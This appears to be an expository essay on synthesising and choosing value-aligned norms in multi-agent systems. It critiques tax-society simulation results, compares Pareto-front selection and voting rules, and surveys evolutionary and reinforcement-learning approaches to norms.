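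Besides adding three values, the five-value experiment roughly doubled the maximum population. The added values also conflict with equality more sharply than fairness does. A cleaner test would add values one at a time and keep the population size fixed. The evidence favours MOEA/DD for this five-value problem, but there is no clear reason to prefer any one of MOEA/DD, NSGA-II and SPEA2 for the two-value problem.

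### Two values that hardly conflict

In NAO's two-value results, the norm set with the highest equality score reached 0.999996, and the one with the highest fairness score still scored 0.99993 on equality. Moving from the first to the second lowers equality by less than 0.0001, compared with 0.35 for the move from the equality regime to the fairness regime in Montes and Sierra's society.

Riad and colleagues attribute this to the small number of evaders, because moving a few people to the bottom of the wealth distribution barely changes the Gini index. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Montes and Sierra found a large trade-off with only ten evaders among 200 agents.

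The chance of catching evaders probably matters more, because most of the conflict between the two values would disappear if the government could catch every evader. It could tax everyone at 99%, fine evaders a further 5%, and share the fund equally. The fine would take everything an evader had left, while honest citizens would keep 1% of their old wealth. After one round, everyone would have nearly the same amount, giving an equality score above 0.99, and the evaders would all be at the bottom, giving a fairness score of 1.

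The original 50% limit on the chance of detection rules this out, because about half the evaders would escape in every round, keep all their money and collect a share of everybody else's. Yet NOVA's two-value norm sets have detection chances of 91.72% and 99.88%. If the search could exceed 50% throughout, it was solving a much easier problem than Montes and Sierra's.

This also explains the highest hypervolumes, which reach 0.9998 for NSGA-II and 0.9994 for SPEA2. A front can cover that much of the region only if it passes very close to the corner where both values have their best scores. The two-value experiment therefore mostly tests how reliably an algorithm reaches that corner. It gives little evidence of how well the algorithm spreads its candidates over real trade-offs, which is the main reason for using an MOEA.

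The fairness formula cannot exceed 1, but the two norm sets have fairness scores of 4.43 and 7 in NAO. A score of 7 would require 400% of the evaders to be in the poorest group. If the error only rescaled the scores, it would not change which norm sets dominate which. But the number of evaders varied at random, and an error that involved this number could have raised some norm sets' scores by chance.

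Riad and colleagues later published scores for NOVA that stay within the proper range and are much lower. Its most balanced two-value norm set scores 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness. They sampled many ten-round histories after the search ended, whereas their description of the algorithm suggests that the optimiser used the society's state after a single round. A norm set that looks nearly perfect after one lucky round may do worse over ten. Better-scoring norm sets may also have lost the vote, so the size of the drop does not measure the error in the search.

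### What lies on the five-value front

Conflict is much easier to find among the five values. NAO lists the norm set with the highest score on each:

| Best for | Equality | Fairness (as printed) | Group 5's wealth | Group 4's gain | Low tax on group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.00 | 6.53 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Fairness | 0.76 | 7.00 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Group 5's wealth | -0.60 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
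| Group 4's gain | -0.49 | 2.83 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Low tax on group 1 | -0.23 | 6.23 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Equality and the wealth of group 5 are almost exact opposites. Under the norm set best for equality, the richest fifth holds a fifth of all wealth, which is the least it can hold. Under the norm set best for group 5, it holds 99.9% of all wealth, and the poorest group pays tax at 98%. The equality score of -0.60 fits this, because the Gini index is 0.8 when one fifth of the population owns everything in equal parts.

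Low taxes for group 1 and gains for group 4 both reach their highest scores under the same norm set. Group 4's score of 1.05 means in effect that the group pays no tax and receives the entire fund, including the 5% interest. The poorest citizens, group 1, can therefore score perfectly on their own value while group 4 gets all the money the government hands out.

To study these relations, Riad and colleagues took the ten best norm sets for each value and looked at how the other scores changed. They concluded, for example, that pursuing group 5's wealth harms equality most, but also harms fairness and group 4's gain. Yet the best norm set for group 5 has a reported fairness score of 6.91, close to the maximum of 7. The ten best norm sets for one value come from one end of the front, so they may not show much about how the values trade off in the middle, where a compromise would probably lie.

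If one norm set scores higher than all others on some value, no other can dominate it, however badly it scores on the rest. Making group 5's wealth an objective therefore ensures that the true front includes a society in which that group owns about as much as the norms allow, and no MOEA will remove that society for being unjust. If a norm set is on the front and no other has the same scores, it also stays there when an objective is added, so a longer list of values generally gives people more norm sets to choose from.

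### The comparison with single-value searches

Riad and colleagues compare NOVA's two-value norm sets with Montes and Sierra's best ones for equality and for fairness, and claim better results even though NOVA pursues both values at once. The scores they print are:

| Norm set | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra, best for equality | 0.95 | 0 |
| Montes and Sierra, best for fairness | 0.59 | 0.93 |
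| NOVA, balanced | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| NOVA, high equality | 0.93 | 0 |

NOVA's balanced norm set neither dominates nor is dominated by either of Montes and Sierra's. It produces less equality than the first and less fairness than the second. Many people would prefer it to both, but that depends on how they weigh the values.

In the scores Riad and colleagues print, Montes and Sierra's best norm set for equality dominates NOVA's high-equality norm set. However, Riad and colleagues give Montes and Sierra's norm set a fairness score of 0, while Montes and Sierra reported -0.28. With -0.28, neither norm set dominates the other. Riad and colleagues do not explain the difference, which might come from a new simulation with a different number of evaders.

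The comparison also leaves out Montes and Sierra's two later regimes, which were designed to balance the values and are a harder test. On paper, the balanced NOVA norm set dominates the maximin regime, which scores 0.74 on both values, and is not dominated by the product regime, which scores 0.71 and 0.88. Adding it to Montes and Sierra's four points would raise their hypervolume from 3.50 to 3.63 and fill part of the gap between equality scores of 0.74 and 0.95. It would also show that a society can have far more equality than under the maximin regime without giving up fairness.

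Neither NOVA norm set satisfies the rules of the original society. In all four of Montes and Sierra's regimes, more than half the evaders escape in an average round. With NOVA's balanced norm set, about one in twelve escapes, and with its other norm set, almost none do. These lower escape rates give NOVA a large advantage because the fairness score depends on making evaders poor.

The shares of the common fund are also too large in both norm sets. They add up to about 269% in the high-equality one and 276% in the balanced one. If the simulation used these numbers as printed, the government handed out far more money than it collected, and total wealth more than doubled each round under the balanced norm set. That would also make equality easier to achieve, because the Gini index measures relative differences. With the balanced norm set's average tax rate and equal shares for everyone, one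 round would shrink the relative gap between two honest citizens to about 17% of its former size, compared with about 37% if the shares added up to 100%.

Riad and colleagues do not mention rescaling the shares in either version, and rescaling would not lower the detection chances anyway. Their claim to have beaten Montes and Sierra has no sound support because the two sets of norms come from societies with different rules.

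A fair test would not need much more computing power than Montes and Sierra used. An NSGA-II search with 100 norm sets, 500 generations and 500 histories per evaluation would take 25 million histories, the same as one of their searches at its maximum length, and they needed four searches to get four points. NSGA-II would outperform those four searches if it kept to their limits and found a front with a hypervolume above 3.50, confirmed on fresh histories.

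## Choosing one norm set from the front

A government can enact only one tax code at a time, and Pareto dominance does not determine which code on the front to choose. None of Montes and Sierra's four regimes dominates another, so choosing one means treating some amount of equality as worth some amount of fairness, even if the selection rule looks purely geometric.

### Knee points

Engineers often choose a knee, which is a bend in the front. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) defines it as a point where a small improvement in one objective causes a significant deterioration in another. A common way to find it is to rescale both objectives so that each runs from 0 to 1 along the front, draw a straight line between the two extremes, and take the point farthest from the line. In the tax society, the extremes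 are the equality and fairness regimes.

| Regime | Equality | Fairness | Equality, rescaled | Fairness, rescaled | Sum of rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximin | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 1.24 |
| Product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If $x$ and $y$ are the rescaled scores, the distance from the line is $(x+y-1)/\sqrt{2}$. This comes to 0.19 for the product regime and 0.17 for the maximin regime, so the product regime is the knee.

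*Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) describes mathematical selection methods as "consistent, objective, and impartial". They are certainly consistent. But the point farthest from the line is simply the one with the highest sum of rescaled scores, so with two values this rule is a weighted sum. The rescaling sets the weight on equality:

$$w=\frac{1/0.35}{1/0.35+1/1.21}\approx 0.78.$$

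The value 0.78 follows from treating the full range of equality on the front (0.35 points) as worth the same as the full range of fairness (1.21 points), and nobody chose it directly. *Minimum Manhattan Distance Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Making in Multiobjective Optimization* (2017) defends knees on the ground that a substantial percentage improvement in one objective can outweigh an insignificant loss in another. That argument is reasonable only if equal percentage changes in different objectives matter equally.

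The ranges also depend on norm sets that few people would want. Suppose a longer search found one that scored 0.96 on equality and -0.80 on fairness. The implied weight on equality would rise to about 0.828, and the knee would move to the maximin regime, even though the scores of the maximin and product regimes stayed the same.

Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, point out that no quantitative definition of a knee is widely accepted. One alternative selects the point where the front bends most sharply between its neighbours, and another selects the point with the best weighted total for the largest number of weights. Both select the product regime. A third measures how much the best available weighted total would fall, averaged over all weights, if each point were removed in turn. Taken literally, this one selects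 the equality regime, whose removal lowers the total by about 0.018 on average, against 0.011 for the product regime. The equality regime is selected because of the gap in the front around it, where the search found no close replacement.

Giovannelli and colleagues propose minimising the largest rate at which one objective worsens as another improves. Their method needs first and second derivatives of the objectives, or approximations to them, which are hard to get from noisy simulations of a tax society.

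### Minimums and priorities

A minimum is easier to explain to the public. The government could require that, on average, at least seven of the ten evaders end up in the poorest group, and maximise equality subject to that. This would select the maximin regime, whereas a minimum of nine would select the product regime. Fairness beyond the minimum is ignored, so choosing which value gets the minimum and which is maximised matters as much as choosing the number.

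Gaps in the front can make this rule erratic. If the government instead maximises fairness subject to a minimum for equality, a minimum of 0.74 selects the maximin regime and a minimum of 0.75 selects the equality regime. Raising the minimum by 0.01 lowers fairness by 1.02 points because the four searches found no norm set between the two regimes. A designer should therefore search the region just above a proposed minimum before applying it.

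With a strict priority ordering, the designer picks the regime that scores best on the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. Putting equality first selects the equality regime, and putting fairness first selects the fairness regime. Two simulated scores almost never tie exactly, so the second value has practically no influence. The designer can relax the rule by treating close scores as ties. With fairness first and a tolerance of 0.1, the fairness and product regimes tie, and the product regime wins on equality. With a tolerance of 0.2, the maximin regime joins the tie and wins. The tolerance therefore limits how much fairness the designer gives up for more equality.

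Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues build a priority ordering into their choice of norms by assigning the values utilities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each 1 more than the sum of those below it. A norm that supports the top value therefore counts for more than a norm that supports all the others. But the method adds up utilities over the whole norm set, so several norms for a lower value can outweigh one for a higher value. In their airport border example, free movement has a utility of 2 and safety has 1, so three compatible safety norms would outweigh one norm for free movement. The utilities also no longer guarantee the priority order when norms promote values by degrees. Weighting the tax scores by 2 for equality and 1 for fairness selects the product regime, whereas strict priority for equality selects the equality regime.

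### Nash bargaining

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two parties who can both gain from a deal but disagree about which one. It takes the outcome each party would get without a deal, called the disagreement point, and chooses the deal with the largest product of gains over it. If the society without taxes is the disagreement point, the rule is

$$\max_N\ (\mathrm{Algn}_{N,\text{eq}}-0.34)\,(\mathrm{Algn}_{N,\text{fair}}+0.59).$$

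| Regime | Gain in equality | Gain in fairness | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Maximin | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.53 |
| Product | 0.37 | 1.47 | 0.54 |
| Fairness | 0.26 | 1.52 | 0.40 |

The product regime wins narrowly. Switching to the maximin regime would increase the gain in equality by 8% but reduce the gain in fairness by nearly 10%, and the rule rejects a switch when the percentage loss is larger than the percentage gain. The maximin regime would win if the product regime's equality score were a hundredth lower, a difference that sampling error could easily produce.

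Unlike maximin, ranking norm sets by their Nash product doesn't depend on how the designer shifts or stretches the scale of a value. For example, measuring fairness from the level expected by chance would multiply every product by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. Adding a norm set with a smaller product also doesn't change which set is chosen, although it can when the designer chooses a knee.

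The value judgement lies mostly in the choice of disagreement point. If the society without taxes had scored 0.45 on equality, the maximin regime would have won, by 0.386 to 0.382. A government could also reasonably use its current tax code as the disagreement point instead of no taxes. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* lists a rule that picks the single point with the largest hypervolume. This is the same calculation, with the hypervolume reference point as the disagreement point. If that point is set at the worst possible scores, -1 and -1, the product regime still wins, but the fairness regime overtakes the maximin regime.

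Nash's bargaining theory is also about people who can refuse a deal, which values such as equality and fairness cannot do. The citizens who care about these values may fare very differently from one another in a society without taxes. For example, tax evaders would lose less than the people the taxes help if bargaining broke down.

### Letting a person steer

Any of the four regimes can be selected, depending on which of these rules is used, so somebody has to choose the rule. It may be simpler to ask that person to choose the norm set directly. In what Giovannelli and colleagues call interactive methods, the computer presents a few undominated solutions, the person indicates which they prefer, and the next round of search concentrates on that region.

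In the tax society, a session might start at the product regime, with the designer asking whether a fall in the Gini index from 0.145 to 0.13 would justify a fall in the share of evaders in the poorest group from 94% to 87%. Someone who says yes prefers the maximin regime. The next question might be whether an index of 0.025 would justify a share of 36%. If the person says no but would still like more equality, the designer knows to spend the remaining simulations on equality scores between 0.74 and 0.95.

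These questions are about outcomes and don't require anyone to put a weight on equality. But the starting point may influence the answers, and the result reflects the views of whoever answers. Questioning everyone takes a lot of work. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that survey-based estimates of people's value systems are limited in scale because they need intense human moderation, and proposes learning them from observed behaviour and demonstrations instead.

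### How NOVA votes

Riad and colleagues have the 200 agents in their tax society vote on which norm set to choose from the front. Each agent draws a preferred norm at random and votes for the norm set with the highest setting for that norm. If it draws the tax norm or the redistribution norm, it considers only the setting for its own wealth group. The norm set with the most votes wins. In a variant, each agent puts a weight such as 0.8 on its preferred setting, spreads the remaining weight over the other settings, and votes for the norm set with the highest weighted total.

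The agents therefore vote on norm settings without considering the values that the search was designed to promote. For example, an agent in the poorest group that draws the tax norm votes for the highest tax on its own group, and an evader that draws the detection norm votes for the greatest chance of being caught.

The winning norm set for the five-value problem is odd, as one would expect. It taxes the five groups, from poorest to richest, at 70.54%, 12.35%, 27.00%, 44.45% and 37.08%. The poorest group pays the highest rate, although its stated value is a low rate for itself, and it scores 0.29 on that value. Group 4, by contrast, scores 1.05 on its own gains. The poorest group also gets the largest share of the common fund, so its members may not be badly off, but that would be luck, since how they would fare was not a factor in the vote.

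The procedure also gives some norms far more influence than others. If each of the four norms is equally likely to be drawn, about 50 agents vote for the highest detection chance and another 50 for the highest fine. The other 100 votes are split among ten numbers (a tax rate and a share of the fund for each of five groups), so each number gets about ten. Unless one norm set leads on several of these, the winner will nearly always be the one with the highest detection chance or the highest fine. The three winners that Riad and colleagues report all have detection chances above 90%. This fits the analysis but doesn't confirm it, because other norm sets on the front may have had similar chances.

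Letting agents vote according to how each norm set scores on their own values would remove the absurdity, but it would not settle how to count the votes.

### An election over three regimes

Suppose nine citizens choose between the fairness, product and maximin regimes, and each ranks them by a personal weighted sum.

| Citizens | Weight on equality | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
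|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | Fairness | Product | Maximin |
| 3 | 0.9 | Maximin | Product | Fairness |
| 2 | 0.7 | Product | Maximin | Fairness |

Under plurality voting, where only first choices count, the fairness regime wins with four votes. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the product regime wins with 11 points against 8 for each of the others. Maximin doesn't use the ballots. It selects the regime whose lower score is highest, which is the maximin regime. The citizens and the three regimes are the same in each case, so the winner differs only because the rule does.

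The result also depends on which norm sets are on the ballot. If the front also contained a near-copy of the fairness regime, and two of that regime's four supporters preferred the copy, the maximin regime would win the plurality vote with three votes. Under the Borda count, near-copies can help the norm set they resemble. Suppose the search added two norm sets close to the maximin regime, one scoring 0.741 on equality and 0.73 on fairness, the other 0.742 and 0.72. Neither is dominated, and all nine citizens rank both just below the maximin regime. With five options on the ballot, a first choice is worth four points, and the maximin regime beats the product regime by 26 points to 23.

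An evolutionary algorithm can easily return dozens of nearly identical norm sets, and where they cluster on the front depends on the algorithm. In the five-value experiment, NSGA-II's solutions clustered at the extremes while MOEA/DD's were spread out, so the same citizens might choose different tax codes depending on which algorithm the designer had used. Merging norm sets with almost the same outcomes before the vote would help, though someone must decide how similar the outcomes have to be.

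A missing region can matter even more. Suppose the tax society has an undiscovered norm set that scores 0.85 on equality and 0.60 on fairness. If it joined the three regimes on the ballot, the five citizens with weights of 0.7 and 0.9 would all rank it first and give it an outright majority, which an election between the three regimes alone cannot reveal.

Citizens may also gain by misreporting what they want. In the plurality election, the two who favour the product regime could vote for the maximin regime, which would beat the fairness regime by five votes to four. They would get their second choice instead of their third. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, if voters may rank the options in any order, every deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards misreporting.

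Groups that supply the formulas for their values can also influence the choice by exaggerating. Supporters of fairness could replace the formula $2\hat{P}-1$ with $3\hat{P}-2$, which also reaches 1 when all the evaders are in the poorest group but falls faster when some are not. The maximin regime's fairness score would drop to 0.61, and the maximin rule would then select the product regime, whose lower score would still be 0.71. This would gain the supporters 0.14 in fairness on the original scale. The trick doesn't work on the Nash product, because stretching a scale doesn't change how the product ranks the regimes.

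With two values, a voting rule can remove the incentive to lie. The norm sets on the front can be ordered from most fairness to most equality, and the government can enact the median of the citizens' favourites, which in the example is the product regime. If each citizen prefers options closer to their favourite over options further away on the same side, nobody can bring the median closer to their own favourite by reporting a false one. With five values, the norm sets on the front can't be ordered along a single line, so this rule can't be used.

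### Separate agreements for separate groups

All these rules produce one winner, which may suit hardly anyone if the citizens hold very different values. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) allows people to form groups and look for an agreement within each one. A person's value system consists of a table that rates every option under every value and a list of weights on the values. Each person also has confidence bounds, which limit how far an agreement may be from their own ratings and weights.

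The method has no central coordinator. In every round, each agent adjusts its ratings towards those of the agents it is linked to, while a second force pulls it back towards its original position:

$$X_i(t+1)=\mathcal{P}\Big[X_i(t)+\varepsilon\sum_{j\in N_i(t)}\big(X_j(t)-X_i(t)\big)+\alpha(t)\nabla u_i(X_i(t))\Big].$$

Here $X_i$ is agent $i$'s table of ratings, $N_i(t)$ is the set of agents it is linked to, $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha(t)$ are step sizes, and $\mathcal{P}$ keeps the ratings within the permitted range. The weights change the same way. Two agents stay linked only while the distance between them is within both agents' bounds, so the network can split into groups. Each group settles on the value system with the highest total utility for its members.

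The utility $u_i$ falls with the squared distance from the agent's own position $x_i$, and it falls faster for values the agent cares about more. For a rating $x$ under a value that the agent weights at $\omega$, the loss is $\left(\frac{x-x_i}{1-\omega}\right)^2$. In one of the paper's examples, two friends rate the safety of a private car at 3 out of 7, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. Moving the agreed rating to 4 would give the first friend a loss of 6.25 and the second a loss of about 2.

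Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method on value systems estimated for 876 people who took part in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. There were six policies and five values, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination. The researchers tried four bounds, which produced 45, 8, 3 and 1 groups, from tightest to loosest. The tightest bounds left one large group and many people on their own, so the researchers favoured the version with eight groups. These groups ranked the policies very differently. One group ranked becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands first, and another ranked it last.

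They also used data from the European Values Study on attitudes to divorce and to homosexual couples as parents, treating each of 36 countries as an agent. Three sets of bounds produced 11 groups, 2 groups and 1 group. In the two-group result, one group leaned towards religiosity and contained most of the Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal. The other group was mainly Western European. In both studies, allowing several agreements gave most participants higher utility than an earlier method that imposes one agreement on everyone.

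This improvement follows partly from the definition of utility, which measures closeness to a person's own value system. An agreement within a smaller group of similar people will usually be closer to each member's values, and putting each of the 876 participants in their own group would give everyone the highest possible utility. The experiments also do not test whether anybody would have accepted these agreements, because the bounds came from quartiles and maximums of the distances between participants, not from asking people how much they would concede.

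The utility function also favours people with lopsided weights. If the five citizens with weights of 0.7 and 0.9 on equality formed a group, each citizen at 0.9 would have almost eight times as much influence on the agreement as each citizen at 0.7, because $1-\omega$ is so small at 0.9. The group would agree on a weight of about 0.88, which selects the equality regime, the citizens at 0.7's least favourite of the four. A person could therefore gain influence by exaggerating, but exaggerating too much would exceed the others' bounds and break the link to them.

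Separate agreements are useful if the groups can live under different rules. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could propose different energy policies in different areas. A tax system that moves money between groups has to apply to all of them, so the government would still have to choose between the agreements.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people would refuse to trade one value off against another. They may hold, for example, that no gain in equality could justify punishing an innocent person, and that it is a mistake even to ask how large a gain would be enough. Others might accept that both values count but find no rate at which gains in one make up for losses in the other.

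Wang (2025) develops the second position in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Slightly improving one option can distinguish incommensurability from a tie. Suppose somebody has no preference between the equality regime and the fairness regime, and the designer then raises the equality regime's fairness score from -0.28 to -0.27. This improvement would break an exact tie, so if the person still has no preference, the regimes are incommensurable for that person.

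Wang treats incommensurability as a property of options, not values. Equality and fairness differ in kind, yet many choices between them are easy. A front contains easy choices, exact ties and incommensurable options, and dominance does not distinguish them. Wang's extreme example of an easy choice is between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options could be undominated, since the first is better for humanity and only the second provides cake. A weighted sum removes incommensurability only by assuming an exchange rate between the values, so that any two options either tie or one scores higher.

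Adding a hard constraint answers part of this objection. If the government must never punish the innocent, the designer can remove every norm set that permits it before the search begins, however well that set scores on equality. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues do something similar with laws already in force, which they can treat as fixed conditions that any new norms must respect. This works well for restrictions on the content of rules, but it is harder for outcomes that depend on chance. A norm set that left no honest citizen destitute in 500 simulated histories might still leave some destitute in up to about 0.6% of histories, at 95% confidence. The designer must then decide how small a risk is acceptable, and reducing that risk normally means doing worse on another value.

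A strict priority ordering also rules out trade-offs, but it can require losses that few people would accept for most values. Putting equality first means giving up 1.02 points of fairness to gain the last 0.21 points of equality, and it would require the same loss even if the gain were only 0.001. Strict priority is more plausible for a few basic protections than for values that everyone wants in large but not unlimited amounts.

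The remaining reply is to show people the front without converting the objectives into a common unit. Wang describes a study of liver transplants by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for deciding how far a donated organ should travel. They compared the policies on total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how ill the recipients were. They identified the dominated policies and left the choice among the others to the policy community. A tax code could be chosen in the same way, with time to deliberate. A self-driving car has to pick a path without that time, and Wang considers human oversight insufficient in many such settings.

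Choosing a point implies a limit on the rate at which people will trade one value for another. People who enact the product regime rather than the maximin regime have declined to give up 0.14 of fairness for 0.03 of equality. But if they found the choice hard and settled it by deliberating, they may not have had such a rate before they chose, and they might decide a similar case differently next year. A designer who used this rate as a fixed weight in the next search would be treating one decision as a lasting preference.

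## When agents react to the norms

Every score on the tax society's front assumes that ten agents always evade and 190 always pay, whatever the tax rate or the fine. If a government enacted one of these norm sets, citizens could work out whether paying is worth it and change their behaviour, so the front could be badly wrong.

### When evasion pays

Suppose a citizen owes tax $T$, the authorities catch evaders with probability $p$, and a caught evader pays $C$ in total, including the fine. Over a single round, evasion pays on average when

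$$T>pC.$$

For example, a citizen with a wealth of 100 might owe 30 in tax and have to pay 80 if caught evading. With a detection chance of 40%, evading costs 32 on average, so paying the tax is cheaper. At 35%, evading costs 28 on average and is cheaper than paying. A small change in one parameter can turn a whole wealth group into evaders, and a simulation with fixed agent behaviour would not show this.

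A caught evader cannot pay more than everything they own. If the tax rate is higher than the chance of detection, evading therefore costs less on average than paying the tax over a single round, however large the fine is. The product regime taxes everyone outside the poorest group at 56% or more and catches only 31% of evaders, so citizens who thought one round ahead would evade.

Citizens who looked further ahead might not evade under the product regime, where the chance of escaping detection ten times in a row is about 2% and 94% of evaders finished in the poorest group. Under the equality regime, most evaders finished as the richest people in the society, so citizens who copied successful people would start evading. The two kinds of citizen would undermine different regimes, so a designer needs to know which kind the society contains.

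Mass evasion can push a norm set off the front. The poorest group has 40 places, so if $E$ citizens evade and $E$ is at least 40, the fairness score cannot exceed

$$2\times\frac{40}{E}-1.$$

If 160 citizens end up evading under the equality regime, its fairness score falls from -0.28 to -0.5 or less. Its equality score probably falls too, because in each round the caught evaders lose much of their wealth and the others lose none. If the equality score drops below 0.74, the maximin regime dominates the equality regime, provided that citizens under the maximin regime keep paying because they see that evaders there usually end up poor.

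The fairness formula also fails when agents can choose whether to evade. If they all evade, the score is -0.6 under any norm set, because one fifth of the evaders must be in the poorest fifth. If none do, the score is undefined because there are no evaders. A designer who wants to reward norms that lead agents to pay needs a different formula.

### Norms that agents have reason to keep

In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) look for norms that agents would follow out of self-interest. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all agents follow it, none gains by switching to another. Norms evolve within the agent population, as agents tend to adopt those that work well for others and unsuccessful norms die out.

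Their agents are cars crossing a simulated junction. After each collision, a program records what the cars could see just before it and treats this as a situation that needs a norm. For two cars that meet, it creates four norms (never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, always give way) and assigns each to a quarter of the cars. A car scores 0 for a collision, 0.7 for avoiding one without moving forward, and 1 for moving forward safely.

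The share of cars that hold norm $n$ then changes by the rule

$$F_{t+1}(n)=F_t(n)+F_t(n)\,[f_t(n)-\Theta_t],\qquad \Theta_t=\sum_m f_t(m)F_t(m),$$

where $f_t(n)$ is the norm's fitness, based on the rewards it has brought, and $\Theta_t$ is the average fitness. In the paper's example, half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. The fitnesses are 0.25 and 0.60, and the average is 0.425. The share that gives way to the right therefore grows to $0.5+0.5\times(0.60-0.425)=0.5875$ after one round.

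In 1,000 simulations, the cars took an average of 54 rounds to settle. When only one of two cars had to stop, they settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51% of the time. When both had to stop, they always learned to do so. When one car followed another, they learned to keep a safe distance in 90% of cases. In the other 10% they took the risk, because the car in front does not always stop. (The paper's table swaps these two percentages, but its later results fit the text.)

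Morales and colleagues then varied the reward for stopping safely, which represents how much the cars mind a delay compared with a crash.

| Reward for stopping safely | What the cars settled on | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never giving way | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Giving way in some situations | Up to 80% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Giving way in every two-car situation that needs it | Up to 93% |
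| 1 | Always giving way, so that traffic stops for good | 100% |

The cars adopted stable norms at both ends of the table, but the norms at one end prevent no collisions and those at the other keep all cars from making progress. Stability shows that agents have no reason to abandon a norm, but their reasons for keeping it may have little to do with safety or any other value. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot produce norms for a goal the agents don't share, and they plan to add sanctions to address this. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues instead choose norms based on the moral values those norms promote, but this doesn't establish that agents would follow them.

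To test stability, the researchers started 100 simulations with every car following one of the evolved norm sets and kept introducing cars with other norms. The original norm set won in every simulation. This may be weak evidence of stability, because the published fitness formula multiplies a norm's rewards by how common the norm itself is. If 99% of cars never give way and 1% always do, the careful cars get 0.7 at every meeting while the others nearly always crash, but the formula gives the careful norm a fitness of 0.014 and the reckless one 0.020. The textbook version, which weights rewards only by how common the other car's norm is, gives 1.4 and 0.02. If the simulations used the formula as printed, a newcomer would have had little chance against almost any established norm.

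### Agents that evolve their own rules

In Morales and colleagues' system, a central program writes the candidate norms, whereas in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022), each agent writes its own. An agent decides whether its owner's phone should ring, using rules such as "if the call is urgent and the caller is a friend, ring". Each agent creates new rules with a genetic algorithm, which picks two fit rules from those that supported a recent action, swaps some of their conditions, and randomly adds or drops a condition. A rule is fit if it accurately predicts its reward, even if that reward is low. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward, giving more weight to fitter rules.

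People nearby can sanction an agent whose phone rings at the wrong moment. In one version of the system, the agent explains its action by disclosing the rules behind it. A neighbour's agent adds these rules to its own reasoning and withholds the sanction if it would then have done the same. The table shows the results for a society whose members give everyone's payoff equal weight.

| Agents | Average payoff | Actions that others saw as compliant |
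|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.68 | 27% |
| Evolving rules | 1.21 | 56% |
| Evolving rules with explanations | 1.94 | 89% |

Agrawal and colleagues report that the results are stable across societies with different degrees of generosity. But when agents gave explanations, the norm that emerged was to ring for every call, including casual calls from strangers to someone in a library. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because a neighbour normally loses 1 point when a phone rings in a library but gains 1 point if they accept the explanation. Without explanations, the agents became more cautious and rang for urgent calls, calls from people they knew, and calls in an emergency room.

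This approach needs no central designer, and the norms can keep changing while the system runs. But nobody sees a Pareto front or chooses a trade-off. The balance between callers, owners and neighbours follows from the payoffs and the weight each agent gives to other people.

### Changing the rewards

A designer who can change what agents gain from their actions can make good behaviour the most rewarding option. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, do this with several values for an agent that learns by reinforcement, trying out actions and learning which ones earn the most reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that an earlier form of the method combined the agent's own goal with one moral objective,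 giving the moral objective the smallest weight that still guaranteed moral behaviour.

The designer first ranks the values. The agent's own goal counts as a value called achievement, which can never come first. Each value has a reward function that is positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. A 2023 workshop version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, sets out three steps:

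1. Find every policy that is best for some set of positive weights on the values. A policy is a complete plan of what to do in each state.
2. Among these, pick the policy that wins under a strict priority ordering of the values. This is the ethical policy, $\pi^*$.
3. Find the smallest weights under which the ethical policy beats all the others.

The last step is a linear program. If $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ lists the total reward that policy $\pi$ is expected to earn on each value, the program is

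$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi^*}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi^*}\ge\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}+\epsilon\ \text{ for every other policy } \pi.$$

All weights must be positive, the weight on achievement is fixed at 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. The agent then learns from the weighted sum of the rewards, so any standard single-objective learning method works.

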